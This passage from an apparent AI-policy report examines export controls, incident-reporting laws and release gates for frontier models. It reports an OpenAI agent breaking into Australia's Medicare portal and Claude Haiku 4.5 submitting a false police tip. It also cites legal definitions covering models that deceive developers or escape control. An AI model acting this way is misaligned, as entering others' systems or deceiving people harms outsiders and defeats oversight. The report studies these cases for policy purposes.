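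In **distillation**, a developer sends a strong model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has often warned that foreign competitors, including DeepSeek, do this with Claude. Chip controls can slow distillation but cannot prevent it, because the expensive part of the work has already been done on American chips. Dagher (2026) reports in *America Must Protect Its Training Data* that American firms also sell training data they have built to Chinese developers, and argues that the government could stop these sales under existing law.

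### What a shortage of chips changes

China's models are not far behind American ones, even though the United States has far more chips and many times the computing power. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that China would probably match American models that year while the United States kept its lead in total computing power. The prediction that China would catch up in 2025 was too early, at least for cyber abilities. Hedlin's *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (2026) cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK's AISI that leading open-weight models, most of them Chinese, were four to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks.

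This is probably because building one good model takes much less computing power than running it for hundreds of millions of people. Chip controls should therefore do more to prevent harms that need very many copies of a model running at once, such as surveillance of a whole population, than to prevent a single intrusion by a skilled group. Schiffer (2026) concludes in *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* that export controls can no longer determine who leads in AI. Even if that is true, the controls can still reduce how much AI China can use.

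The controls may also affect people with no connection to China. Most capable open-weight models are Chinese, so delaying Chinese developers also delays the models that criminals anywhere could download. But if scarce chips encourage Chinese developers to make models that need less hardware, more attackers will be able to run them. Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models, links China's changing hardware to more efficient models and the recent boom in open releases. The available figures do not show which effect is larger.

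### Controls on model weights

The United States tried to control weights directly in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The AI Diffusion Rule required a licence to send certain weights to any other country. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, it applied to closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, because BIS considered training compute a reasonable proxy for ability. Gomes writes that this threshold was roughly double the compute used to train the most advanced models at the time, so the rule would have covered future models and few or no existing ones.

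The rule regulated weights that companies already had commercial reasons to guard, but exempted weights that developers had published for anyone to download, including foreign users. Gomes calls the rule largely symbolic, partly for this reason. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule. Chris McGuire told ChinaTalk that the administration does not enforce the old control on models, yet imposed a new one on Anthropic.

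A control on closed weights could still stop a developer from storing them in a foreign data centre with poor security, or from giving them to a foreign partner who might leak them. It would not stop thieves, because they would ignore the licence requirement. And someone who cannot get the closed weights can download an open model that is several months behind.

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, and that export controls can still work after that only at the right chokepoints. A chokepoint is a stage that many users must pass through, where somebody can stop them. Few attackers own a machine large enough to run the largest open models, such as Kimi K3. Many would have to rent one, so rental could serve as a chokepoint because the company could check who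 its customers are. That chokepoint weakens as developers fit the same ability into smaller models.

*You Can't Export Control the Future*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, argues more broadly for acting where people use AI. It says policy focuses too much on chips and too little on cloud services, identity systems, monitoring and security controls. But someone who runs a small model on a home computer avoids all of these, except perhaps the security controls of whoever they attack.

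A government could also require developers to get a licence before releasing weights abroad. An essay in Just Security objects that developers would then have to check the identity of everyone who downloads a model, which would end open access. The licence requirement would also not address misuse inside the country. The objection is strong for models that add little risk. But if a model could do something far more dangerous than its predecessors, ending open access to it might be the purpose of the control.

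An American licence would not bind a Chinese developer publishing from China. Some US officials have nevertheless proposed export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models, in retaliation for alleged distillation. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* describes an industry campaign against the idea and agrees that a ban would be terrible, but says that developers of open models should still have to reduce foreseeable risks. A ban on American use would also do little to stop foreign attackers, who could keep downloading the models.

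### Whether prompting a model is an export

The law on hosted access is much less settled than the law on chips. The deemed-export rule applies only to a release of technology or source code to a foreign national, and it treats the release as an export to that person's latest country of citizenship or permanent residence. An Anthropic employee from Canada who works directly with the weights of a controlled model probably receives such a release. Lawyers disagree about whether a Canadian customer who only types a question to the model also receives one.

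Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, published in June 2026, calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat the customer's use of the model as a release. The customer sees only an answer, not the model's weights, design or source code. In 2016 BIS explained that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that BIS advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 treated the use of software on a remote server as outside the export rules. The opinions were still on the BIS website in June 2026.

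The government could answer that access to a model is equivalent to its release, because a user who asks enough questions can reproduce much of the model through distillation. The Harvard essay compares this with ordinary software. Programmers can sometimes reconstruct source code from a finished program, known as object code, but the deemed-export rule expressly excludes object code. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not make access to a model an export. The analogy is good but imperfect, because distillation can transfer a wide range of abilities rather than the code of a single program. A court might therefore consider the national security risk from distillation much greater.

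Under a different theory, a model's answers are the export. According to another Just Security essay, today's leading models can probably generate technical information that the law already controls, including information about weapons and about technology with both civilian and military uses. If a model gave a foreign user controlled instructions for making a missile part, the provider would have released those instructions. This theory avoids the problem of what counts as a release, but it would not easily justify the June letter, because Commerce named the two models without identifying any controlled items that their answers would help someone make. The theory better fits a narrower rule, such as a duty to block answers on listed subjects.

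In the letter, Commerce cited its power to set interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security and its power to control items that might reach military-intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown says the models' reported offensive abilities provide some factual basis for the concern about military-intelligence services. But the letter applied to every foreign person in the world, including citizens of US allies, and the firm knows of no precedent for using those powers so broadly.

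Congress has been considering a Remote Access Security Act, which would allow BIS to regulate remote access to controlled items. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS lacks the power now. But legislators also pass laws to remove doubt, so the bill is weaker evidence than the three opinions. The November rule on data centres does not settle whether BIS has that power, because it concerns remote use of computing power rather than queries to a finished model.

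No court appears to have ruled on whether the order was lawful. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company with some Canadian programmers working from Canada, sued on June 23. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reported that the company asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order and planned to seek a preliminary injunction. Legion argues that Commerce exceeded its powers under the export control statute, and that a model and its answers are "informational materials", which a separate law on emergency economic powers protects from government restriction. Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, which left little for an injunction to stop. A future government could send another such letter, and a company could decide to obey it, without either knowing whether it was lawful.

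### What a control on hosted access can achieve

Even a lawful control of this kind would be easy to get around, because a blocked user can switch to a rival's hosted model within minutes or to an open one within hours. According to Lawfare, Z.ai marketed GLM-5.2 in June on the promise of access without borders, under a licence that lets any company run the model on its own hardware. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published an open model built on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. These releases show that foreign substitutes existed, but they are not evidence of what the order caused.

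The burden can also fall on people working to reduce the same risk. The June order cut off the UK's AISI, along with everyone else, while it was testing the two models for safety.

A narrower control on hosted access could be worthwhile against distillation. A developer copying a model needs answers from that model, often in very large numbers, so a rival's product or an old copy is not a perfect substitute. The provider can look for unusual patterns of requests and close the accounts behind them. The copier may open more accounts under false names, but each one takes time and money and risks discovery. This control depends on the provider knowing its customers, but it does not require banning all foreign users.

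### Encryption and intrusion software

American officials have tried to control the export of code before. In the 1990s they classed strong encryption, which scrambles messages so that only the intended recipient can read them, as a munition. Federal investigators pursued Phil Zimmermann over the spread of his email encryption software. By 1996 the Clinton administration had moved most commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's milder controls. Cody says officials retreated because published mathematics could not be contained.

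In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export control agreement among 41 countries, added controls on intrusion software, which is used to break into computers. The wording was vague enough to cover penetration testing, in which a company pays specialists to attack its systems and report the weaknesses. The U.S. Commerce Department proposed a rule to apply the agreement but withdrew it after strong opposition from security researchers and industry.

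The encryption controls failed by displacing harm. They could not keep a published method from foreigners, so whatever harm the government feared could still occur. The intrusion software controls failed differently, by threatening to shift the burden onto defenders whose work looked almost the same as an attack. The June order risked both failures, since attackers had substitutes and defenders relied on the same abilities.

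Both precedents support Cody's contrast between chips and model files. He concludes from it that export controls work on physical goods but not on code. Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, also writes that controls on intangible goods have historically worked far less well than controls on physical ones.

Controls on physical items have generally worked better, but a control's success depends more on whether the supplier can keep hold of the item and whether something similar is available outside the government's reach.

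| Item | Can the supplier keep hold of it? | Is there a close substitute elsewhere? | Prospects for a control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Until the sale | Only weaker or scarcer ones | Can slow a country for years, with leaks |
| Chips rented through the cloud | Yes | Some, including providers in third countries | Good, if providers identify customers |
| Published encryption | No | Yes, anyone can write it | Poor |
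| Closed weights | Yes, unless someone steals them | Open weights some months behind | Fair for a few months |
| Open weights | No, once published | Other open models | Poor after publication |
| Hosted access | Yes | Often a rival's model | Good only if rivals are covered or lack the ability |

Cody is right about open weights, but his argument does not show that a government could never control a closed model. Encryption spread because its methods were public and ordinary computers could run them. Closed weights are also code, but a developer can keep them on its own servers for as long as its security holds. Chips are physical, but someone in another country can rent them without moving them. The June order covered one company's hosted models while GPT-5.5 stayed available. An order covering one company's chips would have had the same problem if an equally good competitor could still sell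 its own.

### China's draft controls

China may soon control AI exports too. On October 16, 2026 it proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would cover deploying a restricted model overseas, but not foreigners' use of it through a website, an app or a programming interface. In June, by contrast, the US government treated this kind of hosted access as an export.

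The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or research papers. New open-source exports would go through a simplified licensing procedure. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

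The exemption reflects the same limit as the American rule of January 2025, since neither government can recall weights from foreign computers. But the licensing procedure for new releases could go further than the American rule, which did not restrict open weights. If Chinese officials can refuse a licence before a developer publishes a model, they can act while the developer still has the only copy. Because many of the strongest open models come from China, such a refusal could limit what attackers worldwide can download more than any American control on weights could.

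It is unclear whether they would use the power that way. Two months before the draft, Webster (2026) noted in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Xi Jinping had called in July for both encouraging open source and ensuring "security and controllability", and concluded that China had not decided how to balance the two. A simplified procedure suggests that officials expect to approve most releases. Even under a strict procedure, attackers could still use the models already published and any that developers in other countries release later.

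## Requiring developers to disclose and report

A disclosure rule does not take anything away from attackers, so they do not need to find a substitute. It reduces risk only if someone acts on what the developer reports. A developer can therefore comply fully while the risk stays the same.

### How a report can lower risk

Disclosure can help people outside the company prepare. If a bank learns that a new model can find flaws in banking software, it can look for those flaws before criminals have a similar model. Disclosure doesn't help if the report never reaches the bank, or if the bank has nobody to fix the flaws.

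A report can also lead a regulator or a customer to act. A regulator needs the legal power to order a change and enough experts to judge the report. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to review incident reports but doesn't let the office order a developer to repair or withdraw a model. Customers need another supplier and reports they can compare. SB 53 lets each large developer choose its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, so two companies' reports may measure different things.

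Developers may also take more care because they expect outsiders to read what they publish. This can work even if nobody responds to most reports, as long as the developer believes that somebody might. Secrecy and small fines weaken that belief. SB 53 strengthens it by letting California's attorney general seek a fine when a large developer breaks its own published safety framework. The developer can loosen the framework, but must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

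In the formula, these steps determine b, the fraction of harm the rule blocks. Suppose a report reaches someone with the power to act 70% of the time, that person acts in 70% of those cases, and the action comes soon enough in 70% of those. The report then makes a difference about a third of the time. If nobody has the power to act, the rule can block harm only through the developer's expectation of scrutiny.

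### What the main rules require

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect a year later. New York's governor signed the first version in December 2025 and an amended one on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, copies much of SB 53's wording. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* (2025) is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the binding AI Act.

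| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10^26 operations | The same | Models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations |
| Who has the fullest duties | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million | The same | Companies that signed the safety chapter |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe it happened | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
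| Who receives the report | California's Office of Emergency Services | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Both state laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU Code allows developers two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

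The penalties differ far more than the deadlines. The EU could fine a company with a turnover of $10 billion up to $300 million, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation. An earlier draft of SB 53 had a maximum of $10 million, according to a California Assembly committee analysis.

Both state laws require large developers to publish a safety framework and, when they release a model, a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk. Developers with less revenue only have to publish basic facts about a model, such as its intended uses. They must also report incidents, but the fines in both laws apply only to large developers, so a smaller company that conceals an incident breaks the law without facing its main penalty. New York's law also exempts academic research by universities. In Europe, a company that refuses to sign the Code, as Meta did in July 2025, must still meet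 the Act's duties in some other way.

### What counts as an incident

The two state laws define a "critical safety incident" in the same way. It has to be one of these:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or takes them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk causes actual harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its own developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

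A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It must also involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, a model that escapes control, or a cyberattack or serious crime that a model commits without meaningful human oversight. Even the Binance theft, which Roberts put at $6.3 billion, would probably not qualify, because people directed the attack.

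According to the California Assembly's analysis, amendments limited some kinds of incident to those that result in harm. The argument for a narrow definition of an incident is that a small office can read a few serious reports properly but not hundreds of trivial ones. The drawback is that the office learns of most near misses only if a company volunteers them, even though near misses reveal dangers without causing harm.

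The laws handle marginal risk more carefully. They exclude dangerous information that people can already find in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. A developer can't excuse a harmful answer by pointing out that a rival's model gives it too, so developers can't use that excuse to escape the law through a long series of small increases in risk.

California and New York both exempt incident reports from public records requests. The California Legislature reasoned that publication could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. This is sensible for an unrepaired flaw, but customers, and other companies with the same problem, may not learn about the flaw. California will publish anonymised totals from January 2027 and New York from January 2028.

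### Federal bills and pre-emption

A federal law can override, or pre-empt, state laws on the same subject, and SB 53 expressly does not apply where this happens. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft Great American AI Act with a three-year pre-emption clause. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the draft with the state laws. The draft gave developers 15 days to report an incident, so reporting would have been slower if it had replaced New York's duty.

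The same two representatives then introduced the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues from both parties. The House referred it to committee on July 23, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The bill would cut the deadline to 72 hours and create a public register of leading developers. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that three of the bill's four kinds of incident require no actual harm: unauthorised access to weights, loss of control, and deception of the developer. A new under secretary of commerce would receive the reports and license the private organisations that check developers' work, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The reports would at least go to an official who also writes the rules.

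Another bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would give developers seven days to report an incident. It would cover attempts to evade oversight and newly found abilities that enable cyberattacks, according to PRIA's *HR9477*.

House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The executive branch has also tried to limit state laws. EPIC, a privacy group, has contested every federal move towards pre-emption since December 2025 and argues that no president or agency can erase a state law (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*). Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. Smith and colleagues (2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*) expect the patchwork of state laws to survive but think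 a federal standard has become possible. For now, a developer should plan on complying with both states' laws.

### Whether activity moves out of reach

Disclosure rules could displace harm if risky work moved to companies, places or uses the rules don't cover. The state laws are too new to have much of a record, so the arguments below are predictions based on the laws' wording.

The state laws count computing used for both the original training run and later fine-tuning toward the threshold of 10^26 operations, which closes one loophole. They do not mention the computing that went into a different model whose answers the developer copied. A developer could therefore stay below the threshold by training a model on those answers, a method called distillation, and the new model could still have many of the abilities of one above the threshold.

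The revenue threshold leaves a different gap, because a company can be highly valued long before it has much revenue. *Congress moves at tech pace* mentions SSI, an AI start-up worth $32 billion whose website had about 320 words. If such a company trained a model above the computing threshold but earned less than $500 million a year, neither state would require it to publish a safety framework. The California Legislature recognized part of this problem when it wrote that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and it told a state department to review the definitions every year from 2027.

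Developers look less likely to move elsewhere. New York's law covers any model that a company develops, deploys or operates even partly in the state, so escaping it would mean giving up New York customers. A foreign developer that only publishes weights has no such customers to lose, and a state would struggle to collect a fine from it. But Chinese companies were publishing open models before either law existed, so they are a gap in coverage. The gap would become displacement only if the laws caused people to switch to those models.

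Developers also have to report less about some uses. For internal use, they submit only confidential summaries. Giving outsiders a model mainly so that they can develop or evaluate it doesn't count as deployment in either state, so a long "evaluation" with many partners could postpone the public report. SB 53 doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract.

The incentive to do any of this is weak. Writing reports costs little compared with training a leading model, and a $1 million fine is 0.2% of the revenue at which a company counts as large. A company would be unlikely to redesign a model to avoid these costs. The fine also gives a company little reason to report something that could cost it far more in lost customers.

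### Who repairs the flaws that AI finds

Reporting can shift work onto the people who receive the reports, even when it works as intended. Someone who finds a software flaw normally tells the maintainers privately and gives them time to fix it before publishing the details. AI has made flaws much easier to find, but maintainers still have to confirm each report, write a fix and check that it breaks nothing else.

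Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its models have found. In a critical review, the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). About 4% of the total were therefore marked as fixed.

Anthropic's practice can reasonably be defended. The flaws existed before its models found them, and attackers with similar models could find them too. The ledger's low count of repairs is also poor evidence that the reports were useless, because the ledger captures one moment and repairs take time. It apparently omits some repairs by members of Anthropic's programme as well, since Mozilla alone fixed more flaws in one version of Firefox than the whole ledger marks as fixed.

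The defence doesn't remove the burden on maintainers, many of whom are volunteers. Suppose a maintainer receives 50 reports at once and can repair five flaws a month, so the last repair comes after ten months. If the finders publish everything after three months, a common practice, attackers can learn of 35 flaws that are still unrepaired. Even without publication, the maintainer may spend the first month on minor flaws and leave a serious one open.

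A law that required developers to report every flaw their models find would make this worse unless it also provided for repairs. It could require developers either to rank the flaws by severity and supply a tested repair with each report, or to pay for maintainers' time. Publication could then wait for a repair, up to a fixed deadline so that a careless maintainer can't keep users from ever learning about a flaw.

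### The Medicare breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It reached both public and non-public files, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026). The government learned of this only in September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long", according to *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long' for OpenAI* (Kobie, 2026).

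The known damage was small. Albanese said that, at that stage, no personal information was believed to have been accessed (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). But Hollingworth reported in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (2026) that three other government systems might also have been compromised. Australian officials had no reason to examine those systems until OpenAI disclosed the hack.

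On these facts, neither state law would have required a report. Nobody died or was injured, the damage was far below $1 billion, and the complaint was that the agent had entered an outsider's system, not that it had deceived OpenAI. Even if the breach had qualified, OpenAI would have reported it to an office in California or New York. SB 53 allows California to pass reports to the federal government and state agencies, but doesn't require anyone to tell the victim.

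The EU Code comes closer because its five-day reporting deadline covers serious cybersecurity breaches. If the Code applied to the agent's model and the AI Office considered the breach serious, OpenAI would have had to report it within five days, but to EU regulators. The FRONTIER Act might also have required a report, to the US government, because breaking into a portal could count as loss of control even if no one was injured.

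### The Philadelphia tip

On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic had assigned the model to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic told the police on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The police called the 81-day delay, which they put at two months, "unacceptable".

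The police had marked the tip as spam, so it probably wasted little of their time. A more convincing tip could have sent detectives after an innocent person. The state laws would not have covered that either, unless somebody died or the model had deceived Anthropic itself. It is also unclear whether training Haiku 4.5, a small model, took enough computing to exceed the laws' threshold.

The police complained that Anthropic took too long to detect the tip as well as to report it. A reporting deadline that starts at discovery does not limit the time taken to detect an event, so a company that rarely checks what its agents have done can obey a 72-hour rule and still report months after the event.

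### What a firm duty would have changed

A duty that fitted both cases would apply whenever a developer's system entered or acted on someone else's system without permission, whatever the damage. The developer would have to tell the affected organisation within 72 hours of having good reason to believe this had happened. The developer would also have to review its agents' records at fixed intervals, so that it could not delay the deadline by failing to look.

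If OpenAI knew of the Medicare breach by the end of June, such a duty would have required it to tell Australia by July 3, at least 60 days before Australia learned of it. Officials could then have closed the gap and checked the other three systems while the records were fresh. If OpenAI discovered the breach later, the gain would have been smaller. In Philadelphia, with a weekly review and a 72-hour deadline, the news would have come by July 28, ten weeks sooner. Anthropic might then also have restricted its internal evaluations before October, when it suspended their live internet access.

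Telling the victim of an intrusion directly is better than relying on a distant regulator to pass the message on, because a victim that knows about the intrusion can start to investigate. An early report can't undo a break-in, and it doesn't guarantee a quick response. Emails and texts described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reveal "delays and worries in Canberra".

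Companies already disclose some incidents that no law covers. By October 16, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Most dated from May or June, so readers learned of many months after they happened. Other developers can use the list to look for the same faults in their own agents. But a company that discloses voluntarily decides what to include and when to publish, so a rise in the count could mean more misbehaviour, better detection or greater candour.

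A firm duty to report might lead some developers to look less hard for problems, because those that look hardest would have the most to report and would appear the most dangerous. A regulator could reduce that temptation by reserving the heaviest fines for late reports and missed reviews, and by being more lenient about incidents that developers report promptly.

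## Attaching rules to the release decision

A release gate makes a developer meet some condition before offering a model to anyone outside the company. The condition might be a set of tests, a waiting period, a limit on who gets the model first, or a government's permission. Reporting duties usually begin later, once something has gone wrong.

### The case for a release gate

A rule attached to the release decision needs the cooperation of only the handful of companies that can train a leading model, while hundreds of millions of people use the results. A regulator with a small staff could examine every important release, but only a tiny fraction of uses. A release also happens on a known date, and one company is plainly responsible for it. Responsibility is harder to assign when harm comes from a combination of a model, a builder's tools and a user's instructions, because each party can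 blame the others.

Tests before release can find a danger while few people are exposed to it, which matters most for irreversible harms. Arms Control Today's *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* points out that decisions about whether and how to release a model can directly affect the risk from weapons of mass destruction.

The case for attaching rules to release is strongest for open weights, because nobody can detect misuse or enforce guardrails once a capable model runs on local hardware, as the Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* notes. If a regulator wrongly approves a hosted model, the provider can change or withdraw it once somebody notices, but the mistake is permanent if the weights are public. A regulator can therefore reasonably set a much stricter condition for publishing weights than for opening a hosted service.

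A rule that makes release depend on passing tests can only catch the problems those tests cover. Ziosi and colleagues find that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature, and that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. An imperfect test is still better than none, as long as passing it does not persuade people to drop their other precautions.

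### From GPT-2 to frontier regulation

Developers were releasing models in stages before any government asked them to. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote plausible paragraphs of text, but published only a small version because it feared that people would use the full model to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. But by August, about six months after the announcement, two recent computer science graduates had already got round the restriction by building and publishing their own copy.

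In 2023 several proposals would have made this kind of caution a legal requirement. In May, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable models. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023), published in July, gave three reasons to intervene early: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, safeguards on a deployed model are hard to make reliable, and abilities spread once a model is released. It proposed safety standards, registration and reporting, and enforcement powers that might include licensing. Congress passed no such law. President Biden's executive order in October required developers to report on their training and tests, but not to ask permission.

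### Buying time to prepare

Even a rule that only postpones a release can reduce harm if people use the delay. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, made this argument in 2025 in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She was responding to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who wanted to keep dangerous models away from terrorists by controlling chips, weights and safeguards.

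Toner's objection starts from the fact that training the best model gets more expensive every year, while reaching any fixed level of ability gets cheaper. An ability that first needs a world-class computing cluster may run on a laptop with a good gaming chip a couple of years later. A rule about the most advanced models can therefore focus on a few developers, but a rule meant to deny everyone a particular ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, has to cover more people and machines each year. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less and less uranium, until anyone with a large plot of land falls under suspicion. The Knight First Amendment Institute adds that nuclear controls took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and were enforceable only because the weapons depend on a physical bottleneck.

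Toner recommends treating the gap between the best models and widely available ones as an "adaptation buffer". It begins when people can clearly foresee a dangerous ability and ends when that ability is widespread. A government can lengthen the buffer by delaying wide release or by forecasting dangerous abilities earlier. Suppose open-weight models match a new closed model after six months. If the danger becomes clear only when the closed model appears, defenders have six months to prepare. If tests of earlier models had revealed it six months sooner, they would have a year, without any rule restricting anyone.

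Defenders then have to use that time. Toner's examples include helping operators of critical infrastructure rework their security, building new AI abilities into defensive software before attackers get them, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and stockpiling protective equipment. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already called for more such work to complement controls on what models can do.

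Toner admits that the buffer might be too short if AI advances very fast, or that the necessary repairs might be too difficult. The argument is also only about misuse. Toner is much less hopeful that buffers would help against a loss of control, because people have long experience of adapting to criminals using new tools but no experience of adapting to machines more capable than themselves.

### What the restriction on Mythos Preview bought

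Project Glasswing is the best test of the buffer argument so far. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that it would give Mythos Preview to selected defenders, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, but not release it to the public. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) thought this restriction necessary to give the software industry time to prepare, but expected abilities like Mythos Preview's to spread before long.

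| Date in 2026 | Days since the announcement | Event |
|---|---|---|
| April 23 | 16 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 |
| May 22 | 45 | Anthropic and its partners have found more than 10,000 serious flaws |
| June 2 | 56 | Anthropic extends the programme to about 150 more organisations |
| June 9 | 63 | Anthropic releases Fable 5, a Mythos-class model with stronger safeguards, to everyone |
| October 16 | 192 | Epoch AI puts open-weight models six to seven months behind closed ones in cyber abilities |

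The restriction gave defenders as little as 16 days against attackers who use hosted models. GPT-5.5 came close to Mythos Preview on AISI's simulated corporate attack, but only Mythos Preview completed the second simulation, so defenders probably had longer for the hardest tasks. The restriction gave them more time against attackers who need a model they can download. Epoch AI's estimate implies that the best open model in mid-October was about as capable as the best closed models of March or April. By that estimate, defenders had around six months before a model comparable to Mythos Preview was available without safeguards.

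They used the time well to find flaws, but they were slow to fix them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update published on May 22, said that progress used to depend on how quickly people could find flaws, and now depended on how quickly they could verify, disclose and patch them. Openwall (2026), a site for security specialists, copied the figures from Anthropic's public dashboard that day. Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects and knew of patches for 97, or 6%.

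By VulnCheck's count, the number of reported flaws without a recorded fix had more than tripled by November, from roughly 1,500. The best evidence that the buffer did some good is the repairs that the ledger misses, such as Mozilla's in Firefox. Still, at the pace of the first 45 days, maintainers would have needed almost two more years to patch what Anthropic had reported by May. Keeping Mythos Preview private for another month or two would have done little to reduce that backlog, and giving maintainers money and staff would have done more.

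The defenders' work also doesn't measure what restricting access achieved, because the same partners could have found the same flaws if Anthropic had released the model to everyone. The restriction itself could only have helped by preventing attacks while outsiders lacked access, and nobody can count attacks that did not happen.

A restricted release also lets the developer choose who is protected first. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how the company consulted the security industry, open-source maintainers and the US government before expanding the programme. New members had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. These conditions are sensible for a dangerous tool, but a small company or hospital that could not meet them had to wait for others to find the flaws in its systems.

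### American oversight since June 2026

The US government began taking part in release decisions soon after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. According to Lawfare, the White House cancelled a signing ceremony for that draft hours beforehand, after phone calls from David Sacks and technology executives. Some critics of the draft thought it would slow American companies in the race with China, and others feared that a voluntary review would become a licensing system.

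Section 3(c) of the final order was meant to settle that fear by ruling out any reading of the order as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. But NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) points out that the same section provides for a government benchmark to show when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold, and that a mandatory system would need such a benchmark. In *White House AI Order Gets Security Right* (2026), Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics welcomed the voluntary approach but warned that classified benchmarks and federal determinations could still become a form of gatekeeping that favours established companies.

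Ten days after signing the order, the administration used export controls against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. On June 26, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 as a limited preview at the government's request. It admitted only a small group of partners and shared their names with the government. Altman called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned an open launch. OpenAI also said it did not want this process to become the long-term default, according to Stratfor, a geopolitical analysis firm. Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had approved a broad launch, so the limited stage lasted about 12 days.

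The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. In October, Conner pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that outsiders still did not know which models it covered, who had access to it, or whether it prevented developers from sharing models with other governments. The Information reported in early November that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

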